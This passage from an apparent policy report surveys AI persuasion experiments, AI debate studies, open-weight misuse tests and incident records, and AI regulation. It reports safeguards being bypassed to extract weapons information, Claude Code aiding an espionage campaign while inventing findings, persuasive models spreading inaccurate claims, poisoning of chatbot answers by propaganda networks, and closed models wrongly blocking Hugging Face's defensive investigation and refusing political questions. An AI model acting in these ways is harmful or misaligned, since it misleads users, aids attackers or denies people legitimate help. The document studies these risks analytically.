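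Spiro's last test compared people's errors with models' errors across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, the two were similar (a correlation of 0.87). For example, both people and models overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what we'd expect if people were copying the models. But Spiro found that the change was not significant, and with only five areas, and only eight technology questions in the later period, it could easily be chance.

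He concludes that the models learned their errors from people, and that the danger is that they will confirm mistakes people already make. Someone with a mistaken view might change it after talking to a colleague who disagrees, but not after asking a model that learned the same mistake from the same sources. This resembles the worry about belief lock-in, though the forecasts don't show it happening.

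Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to mislead. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually have no such record. In the feedback-loop model, even slight trust can cause lock-in if a provider learns from enough users.

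### One source or several?

Neither WildChat nor the Metaculus data shows how many people use more than one AI system. That number matters as much as the number of providers, because a choice of systems does not protect someone who uses only one.

Suppose one of five providers has 80 per cent of users and the other four have 5 per cent each. If each person uses only one system, two people chosen at random will use the same one 65 per cent of the time. With equal shares, the figure would be 20 per cent. By this measure, the first market is only as diverse as one with about 1.5 equal providers.

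If five systems had equal shares of users, five sets of answers would stay in circulation, making it harder for one belief to take over the whole society. But people who used only one system would still have no other answers to compare with the ones it gave them. Counting providers therefore isn't enough to measure how much protection people have. Researchers would need to ask people which systems they use, how often they put the same question to two of them, and what they do when the answers differ.

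### How far one conversation moves people

Experiments give much stronger evidence of influence than logs do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which were instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. The average effect across all the conditions tested was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than a 200-word message written by the same model.

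*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four later experiments that compared AI with skilled people. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was human. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, and the top performers could win up to £1,000.

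| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points in comparisons within each experiment, but the debaters' own improvement was not significant.

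The effects extend to behaviour. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, found that conversations with AI also led people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses.

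Chatbots may change votes less easily than opinions on less familiar policies. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of about 10 points.

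### Why AI persuades, and what happens to accuracy

AI's advantage over skilled people seems to come from how much it says. In the 2026 experiments, debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups they tested, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views.

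In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 per cent as accurate, but the methods that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

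When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself does not seem to be what persuades people. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy of persuasive systems is that a system pressed to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. Listeners offer little protection against this. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or invented things was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). An AI system can therefore spread false beliefs without anyone planning a disinformation campaign.

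### Small open models

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways to make open-weight models more persuasive. They retrained the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made them more accurate but had no significant effect on persuasion. They also trained a second model, on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second chose among them.

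The second method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to information about each person added less than half a point on average.

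So a group with modest means could come close to the persuasive power of a leading company's model. But the experiment still relied on OpenAI. The model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service on data from conversations with GPT-4o. A group starting from scratch would need another model to choose replies, and many thousands of conversations with records of how much people's views changed. Hackenburg and colleagues withhold most transcripts from the 2026 experiments partly because others could use them to train such models.

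### How long the effects last

Belief lock-in requires lasting change, and most of the change in these experiments fades. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered questions about policy, the average effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also no longer detectable.

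A single conversation therefore does little permanent damage, but people talk to the systems they use again and again. Suppose one conversation a month moves a user 10 points, and 40 per cent of her total shift from her original view survives each month. Her shift would persist but eventually level off, at about 17 points just after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next.

Those assumptions may be too optimistic. If only 40 per cent of AI's effect survived each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet about 14 per cent remained at the 2026 follow-up. The comparison is rough because the two follow-ups involved different people and models, but it suggests that part of the change lasts longer than the rest and could build up. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

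### Evidence for both sides

Pluralists can take these experiments as a warning about dominant providers. If one company's system answers most people's questions, a small change in its instructions could shift opinion across a whole society. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that this could happen even if everyone had equal access to the best systems, because the companies that build them could decide which positions the systems will argue for. Each participant in the experiments heard only one side, as would a person who relies on a single slanted system.

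Supporters of restriction can cite the model that runs on a laptop, since no provider can stop a propaganda campaign that uses a downloaded copy. The same model would help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents, as Hackenburg and colleagues also note.

Closing the models would not by itself remove the danger. All the AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments were closed models from leading companies, and they argued for the positions the researchers gave them. A provider could bar its system from arguing for certain positions, but such a viewpoint rule would give the provider the power that pluralists fear.

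A limit on the length and speed of persuasive messages would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to judge their content. In the experiment, such a limit removed AI's lead over the coached debaters. Here the two aims conflict to some extent, since a closed provider could enforce the limit but nobody could enforce it on a downloaded model. The limit would also make the system less useful to people who want a full answer. Persuasion is a weaker reason to withhold weights than help with biological weapons, because it is far less likely to cause mass deaths.

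### Opposing AI persuaders

Pluralists hope rival systems will correct each other, as lawyers do in court. The large persuasion experiments don't test this, because each participant talked to only one persuader about an issue. Research on AI *debate* comes closer, because two systems argue opposite sides and a judge decides which is right.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, but barely changed with the single adviser, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

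A single adviser could do more harm than that average shows. When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 per cent still had the right answer at the end. In debates, people who began with the right answer abandoned it 12 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on how confident they had been. The benefit of debate over a single adviser was clear for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for sceptics.

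*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, but did not improve after they questioned a single adviser. The gain was smaller and not significant on a related point that the debate had not covered, so debate may correct one claim without correcting the broader belief behind it.

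Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges, which people might use to assess such arguments for them. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

These results support information pluralism more than they support having many providers. In both studies, the two debaters were copies of one model, GPT-4o in the first and Claude Opus 4.5 in the second. One company could therefore supply the disagreement, much as Mill hoped teachers would stage it for their pupils. But two copies of a model can't raise an objection that the model hasn't learned, and the company could withdraw the second debater at any time. A company could even use a sham opponent to persuade people. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people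 in Japan that added a second AI agent to conversations with an AI persuader. As its title suggests, people may go along when the second agent is persuaded.

None of these experiments tested systems from rival providers against each other. The debates were also fairer than most real contests, because the two sides were equally skilled, had equal space and answered each other in front of the same person. Outside the laboratory, one side may have a better model or reach people far more often, and a user who stays with one system may never see the other side's reply.

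## Misuse tests and incident records for open and closed models

Publishing a model's weights adds danger only if it lets somebody do harm that would otherwise be harder or impossible. Anyone can run a propaganda campaign with a downloaded model, but people also write propaganda by hand or with closed models, and hackers and weapon-makers have other sources of help too. Researchers have tested how much models could help an attacker, and companies and journalists have recorded cases of actual misuse.

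### What a release adds

This added danger is the release's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

1. Specify the threat, meaning who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
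3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of what publishing the weights would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Without such a comparison, a test can overstate or understate the risk a model adds. A model that explains how a known poison works looks dangerous, but withholding the model protects nobody if every university library has the same explanation. Another model might add a great deal of risk without ever revealing a secret, by correcting a beginner's mistakes until an experiment works.

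Many tests still don't measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and found that most studies did not clearly assess it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. In a recent example from CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Mindgard reported that the model then produced dangerous information about weapons and terrorism. This shows that the safeguards were weak, but not how much the answers would have helped an attacker who already had a search engine.

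The result also depends on the baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Suppose a new open-weight model is exactly as capable as both a closed model that refuses dangerous requests and an open-weight model released last month. It adds almost nothing compared with last month's release, but compared with the closed model, it offers the same capabilities without dependable refusals.

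### Small additions can accumulate

Bengio and colleagues argue in the *International AI Safety Report* that requiring each new release to be at most slightly more dangerous than the last can still allow a substantial overall risk, because successive increases can compound even if each one looks acceptable.

If each release raised the chance of a successful attack by 10% of its previous level, and regulators accepted any increase of that size, then after ten releases the chance would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, even though every developer had passed the test. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so two developers who take turns releasing models can each cite the other's model as proof that their own adds little.

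Despite the objection, marginal risk can still guide one developer deciding on one release, but a government faces a different decision. Suppose ten developers each plan to publish much the same dangerous model. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve nothing, because the other nine will publish anyway. A government that could stop all ten would prevent the whole danger, so for that government the marginal risk of allowing publication is the full risk of the model. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse in which even a developer who knows that the model is harmful has no reason to hold back alone.

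A developer can guard against the accumulation by also setting an absolute limit, a level of danger at which it won't publish a model, regardless of what others have done. For this reason, OpenAI's researchers recommended considering both kinds of risk when the company published its own weights in 2025.

### How far open models trail

Marginal risk also depends on how soon open-weight models gain the abilities of the best closed ones. Estimates of this delay have shrunk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 report by the research organisation Epoch AI that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Bengio and colleagues, using 2025 data, put it at less than a year. Epoch's more recent general estimate is four months. For cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that the leading Chinese open-weight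 models trail by four to seven months.

These figures come from standard tests, which may overstate the abilities of models trained to do well on them. An average can also hide large differences between subjects. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some leading closed models in certain categories.

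If a closed provider finds that its newest model can help with an attack, its safeguards protect the public only until a comparable model is available for download. Pluralists can object that a few months of protection do not justify keeping powerful systems in a few hands, but defenders can use those months to repair software or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The length of the delay is also partly a matter of choice, because it would grow if the developers of the strongest open-weight models stopped publishing them.

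### Biological weapons: OpenAI's test of its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. People who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so testing the model only as released would have been a poor measure of the worst that somebody could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and never released the retrained versions. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

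OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It remained below human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. The non-profit SecureBio ran further tests with OpenAI and found the retrained model about as capable as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

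Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

Two choices in the comparison bias it in opposite directions. OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile retraining, so it probably underestimated what they could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But in biology it used a version of o3 without refusals, as a rough stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. Ordinary customers did not have the version without refusals, so an attacker who failed to trick o3 would have gained more from gpt-oss than the scores suggest.

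The tests also measured answers to questions, most of them harmless in themselves, and Wallace and colleagues accept that a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio's involvement provides some check. The assessment is stronger evidence about one release in August 2025 than it is for publishing weights in general. OpenAI's researchers warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

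### Biological weapons: a trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI models can help beginners at a laboratory bench, which high scores on biology questions don't show. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

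Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

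| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the three central tasks, by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual completion of the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main difference amounts to one person, so it is no evidence that AI made people perform worse. The difference in growing cells was just short of statistical significance for the whole group (p = 0.059) but was significant among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

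AI helped least with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

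The trial's main weakness is that few people in either group succeeded. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The tasks were also easier than real weapon-making in some respects, because participants didn't have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials or join the steps into one project. The participants were beginners with both AI and biology. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

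Every model in the trial was closed, but the results are still relevant to open models because a closed model with its safety filters off is a reasonable approximation of an unsupervised open-weight model. If open models trail closed ones by four months to a year, open models about as capable as those in the trial became available for download between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. The trial therefore suggests that open models of that generation offered novices modest help, but it can't establish how much help the models of October 2026 offer.

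A modest multiplier can still matter when the harm is very large. Suppose 50 groups attempt an attack, each with a 1 per cent chance of success without AI. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.5. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, the expected number rises to 0.7, and if AI also leads another 50 groups to try, it rises to 1.4. The trial estimates the multiplier for laboratory tasks but does not measure how many more people would attempt an attack.

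Developers are also less sure about newer models. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. He quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer that publishes the weights of a comparable model a few months later can't withdraw them if the doubts prove justified.

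The only documented case of possible biological misuse in the evidence reviewed here involved a closed model. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

### Cyberattacks

The early evidence on hacking with open models was reassuring but is now out of date. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on hacking puzzles and on breaking into five simulated computer networks. The version they had trained for hacking scored below o3 on every test with a reported score, and no model, including o3, broke into any of the networks without hints. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which the hacking training did little to improve.

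gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert the defenders.

Real attackers were already using closed models by then. In November 2025 Anthropic described one case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a small number. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Some of Claude's findings were exaggerated and others were made up, so the attackers had to check them.

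Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. If the AI Security Institute's estimate applied at that time, open-weight models with similar test results would have appeared by about April 2026. By the same reasoning, models as skilled as the OpenAI systems that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 might be available for download between November 2026 and February 2027. Both dates are rough because tests of hacking skill leave out much of what a real operation requires. The strongest open-weight models need a lot of computing power, so Tse and colleagues expect them to be dangerous mainly in the hands of well-funded attackers.

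Less capable attackers may benefit indirectly because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for a term used for models altered in this way, though that count may include many versions of the same model. Bengio and colleagues write that attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

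The safety of a closed model depends partly on ordinary computer security, because its weights can be stolen. The thieves would have a more capable system than most open ones, without the testing that a responsible developer does before a release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but RAND's doubts about stopping the most capable state attackers also apply here.

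### How open models helped the defenders

The July attack on Hugging Face is also the best real example of open models helping a victim. To work out what the attacking agents had done, the company first turned to advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Their safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used open-weight models to help with the investigation, according to CBS News.

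The mistake is understandable, because a defender who takes apart a hostile program does much the same work as an attacker who studies one. A hazard rule based only on the request can't easily separate the two cases. If every provider had followed the same strict rule and nobody had published any weights, Hugging Face might have had no capable AI system to use. Sharing hazard rules in this way would be a form of monoculture, though earlier they seemed to be the kind of rules that providers could safely share.

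A group of companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia argued more generally in a letter the same month that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' in order to simulate and respond to attacks. Tse and colleagues add that an organisation can adapt an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, which can speed up its response to an attack.

One case can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers. CBS News doesn't say how much the open models contributed, or whether Hugging Face could have managed by asking a closed provider for special permission. The letter's signatories said that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, but Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely.

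The balance between attack and defence probably differs by task. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender must guard against all of them and can't run an unreliable AI system on important machines. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would gain more, at least in the short term. But once a defender fixes a software flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it on systems that install the fix. There is no equally quick remedy for a biological weapon, so the defensive argument for open weights is much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology.

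### Influence operations

Disinformation has more documented cases than any other kind of misuse, and they involve both open and closed models. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) describes five campaigns that used its closed models. Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one from a commercial firm in Israel. The campaigns used the models to write comments and articles, translate texts and invent profiles for fake accounts.

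OpenAI rated each campaign's impact on a six-point scale of how far it spread beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, so none had gained a wide audience among real people. Operators can produce thousands of comments cheaply, but they still need people to read them. The persuasion experiments avoided this difficulty because the researchers paid people to take part in a conversation.

AI can still make a propagandist more productive. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines a website with ties to Russia that began using an OpenAI model to rewrite news articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study did not measure how many people's opinions the site changed.

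Operators have also moved to open models. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian network of fake news sites was running altered versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on its own machines instead of relying on Western AI companies. Closing accounts has little effect on such a network. But the network had already operated with closed models, and an operator who lost access to all AI systems could go back to hiring writers. The marginal risk of published weights in this area seems to be that they make operations cheaper and less likely to be interrupted.

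### Propaganda planted in chatbot answers

Propagandists can also try to reach people through chatbots they don't control. If they fill the web with false articles, a chatbot may find those articles in a search, or its developer may include them in training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, investigated Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that it had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and that they repeated the stories about 33 per cent of the time.

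Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found much less in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* Four chatbots repeated false claims in 5 per cent of their answers and referred to Pravda websites in 8 per cent. Most of those references came in answers to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in information and that the evidence didn't point to successful manipulation. The two studies used different questions and chatbots. NewsGuard also chose stories that the network was known to have spread, so its figure doesn't show how often ordinary users meet such claims.

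This danger has little to do with published weights. The ten chatbots NewsGuard tested were services accessed through a provider, and most ran on closed models. They came from different companies but drew on the same web, so this is another case of shared sources producing shared errors.

Neither study measured what users came to believe. A chatbot's mistake may have more influence than a comment from a fake account, since the user has asked for an answer and may trust the source. But a falsehood that appears only in answers to rare questions reaches few people.

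### What the record leaves out

Most documented cases of attack and espionage involve closed models. This may be because closed models are more capable, so serious attackers prefer them, or because their providers can see what users do and so detect more misuse. Both explanations are probably true, and a count of incidents can't show how much each contributes.

To see how large the distortion could be, suppose that people misuse closed and open models 100 times each in a year, that closed providers notice and report half of their cases, and that outsiders discover 5 per cent of the cases involving open models. The record would include 50 incidents with closed models and five with open ones, although the true numbers were equal. If misuse of open models were five times as common, the record would still include only 25 incidents with open models, against 50 with closed ones.

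The lack of catastrophic misuse of open models so far is some evidence that the models released up to now have not made such attacks easy, because a catastrophic attack would be noticed whichever model the attackers used. But we can infer little from it about more capable models, and almost nothing about failed or unfinished attempts. Özcan and colleagues warn that it should not count as evidence of safety, which is too strong if it means that years without a disaster are no evidence at all.

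Closed providers don't supply a complete record either. They decide which cases to disclose, and outsiders can rarely verify what they report. A disclosure can embarrass a company by showing that its safeguards failed, but it can also make the company look vigilant and support its case against open rivals. Providers may also miss a patient attacker who spreads the work across several accounts or services.

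Some use of open-weight models is visible because many people run them through a cloud company or a hosting service. Kapoor and colleagues point out that services dedicated to hosting models know which ones their customers use and could work with developers to monitor abuse. Use is hardest to see when people run a model on their own machines. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed systems, though they accept that these signs wouldn't give a full picture.

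How much outsiders can discover depends on the kind of misuse. Propaganda has to appear in public to have any effect, and careless operators sometimes leave traces of the model in the text, so independent researchers can find campaigns that used downloaded models. A cyberattack leaves evidence on the victim's machines, but that evidence may not show whether the attacker used AI, or which model. Somebody who plans a biological attack with a model on a private computer may leave no evidence until the attack itself. The incident record is therefore least informative about biological attacks, which are the strongest reason for restricting open weights, and decisions about that risk have to rest mainly on tests done before release.

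## Laws, company rules and public positions

Pre-release tests protect people only if someone can block the release of a model that fails. Whoever has that power may also be able to influence what the model says about politics, so it matters who writes the rules and whether they keep rules about hazards separate from rules about viewpoints.

### The US order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and to admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

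A neutrality rule regulates viewpoints, so somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, and the order gives officials one-sided guidance. It names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. A model trained to present systemic racism as settled fact would clearly break the rule. So should one trained to present it as a myth, but all the order's examples of bias are of the first kind.

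The order starts from nearly the same premise as the pluralist argument, that AI will play a critical role in how Americans get information. Pluralists conclude that people need several independent sources, while the order sets one standard for every AI system the government buys.

The order is a limited form of central control because it applies only to government purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry it out. His instructions lapse after two years unless the director decides otherwise. They exempt models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, though the agency should still check them. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was applying the rules to its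 own purchases.

If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, an agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (AP News, 2025) reported that the order encouraged technology companies to censor their chatbots. If a company finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same model than to make a separate version for the government, a rule for government purchases will also change the answers that ordinary users get.

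Disclosure is probably the most useful part of the policy for pluralists. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality standard by revealing its model's ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the standing instructions it gives the model. So a slanted model is acceptable if the slant is disclosed. Vought also lets agencies ask what a vendor's filters block, and whether anyone altered the model to satisfy a foreign government. The answers could expose soft censorship that users can't see. But vendors only have to give these answers to the agency, not to the public.

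### China's content rules and its open releases

China's rules cover every generative AI service that a company offers to the public on the mainland, so they reach much further than the American order that AP News compared with China's state-driven approach. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require these services to uphold "core socialist values". The same article of the measures forbids content that promotes terrorism or incites separatism. One provision can therefore cover both a call for violence and a peaceful argument for Taiwanese independence. Mill feared that powers against crime would spread to opinions in this way.

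Yet the Chinese government encourages companies to publish weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" and also for "security and controllability". Webster concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. The government could at any time stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considered the risks of recent releases such as Kimi K3 acceptable.

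Webster thinks the Chinese government has little reason to fear models that anyone can modify, even though it censors the country's chatbots. Developers build some political restrictions into the weights before release. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Anyone who wanted to spread an uncensored model's answers would have to use Chinese online platforms, which verify users' identities and monitor their posts. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely than political dissent to trigger a crackdown.

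This limits what published weights can do for information pluralism. They keep a model available, but a government that controls communication channels can still stop the model's answers from reaching many people. Outside China, the same releases give people models they can inspect and retrain. China keeps strict central control of viewpoints at home while being a leading supplier of open weights to the world, which confirms that a country can decide on viewpoint control and open weights separately.

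### The European Union's treatment of open models

The EU's AI Act gives open models lighter duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. It measures power mainly by the amount of computation used in training. According to PPC Land, an advertising technology trade publication, European Commission guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for a "general-purpose" model at 10²³ operations. Developers who publish such a model under a free licence are exempt from much of the required technical documentation, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

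The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. These rules mostly address hazards rather than viewpoints. The accompanying code of practice covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The manipulation category comes closest to regulating viewpoints, but a regulator could define manipulation by its methods, such as deception or targeting vulnerable people, without judging the opinion being promoted.

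A threshold based on training compute can miss a small model with one dangerous skill. Hackenburg and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The model has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), that training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7 per cent of the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

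### Rules that companies write for themselves

Providers still write most of their own content policies, and these policies have drawn complaints from several sources. The White House order cites one model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. The comparisons of AI outputs found high refusal rates for political questions, and the rates varied by language and provider. In each case, a company's choice applied to everyone who used its system, regardless of what they would have chosen.

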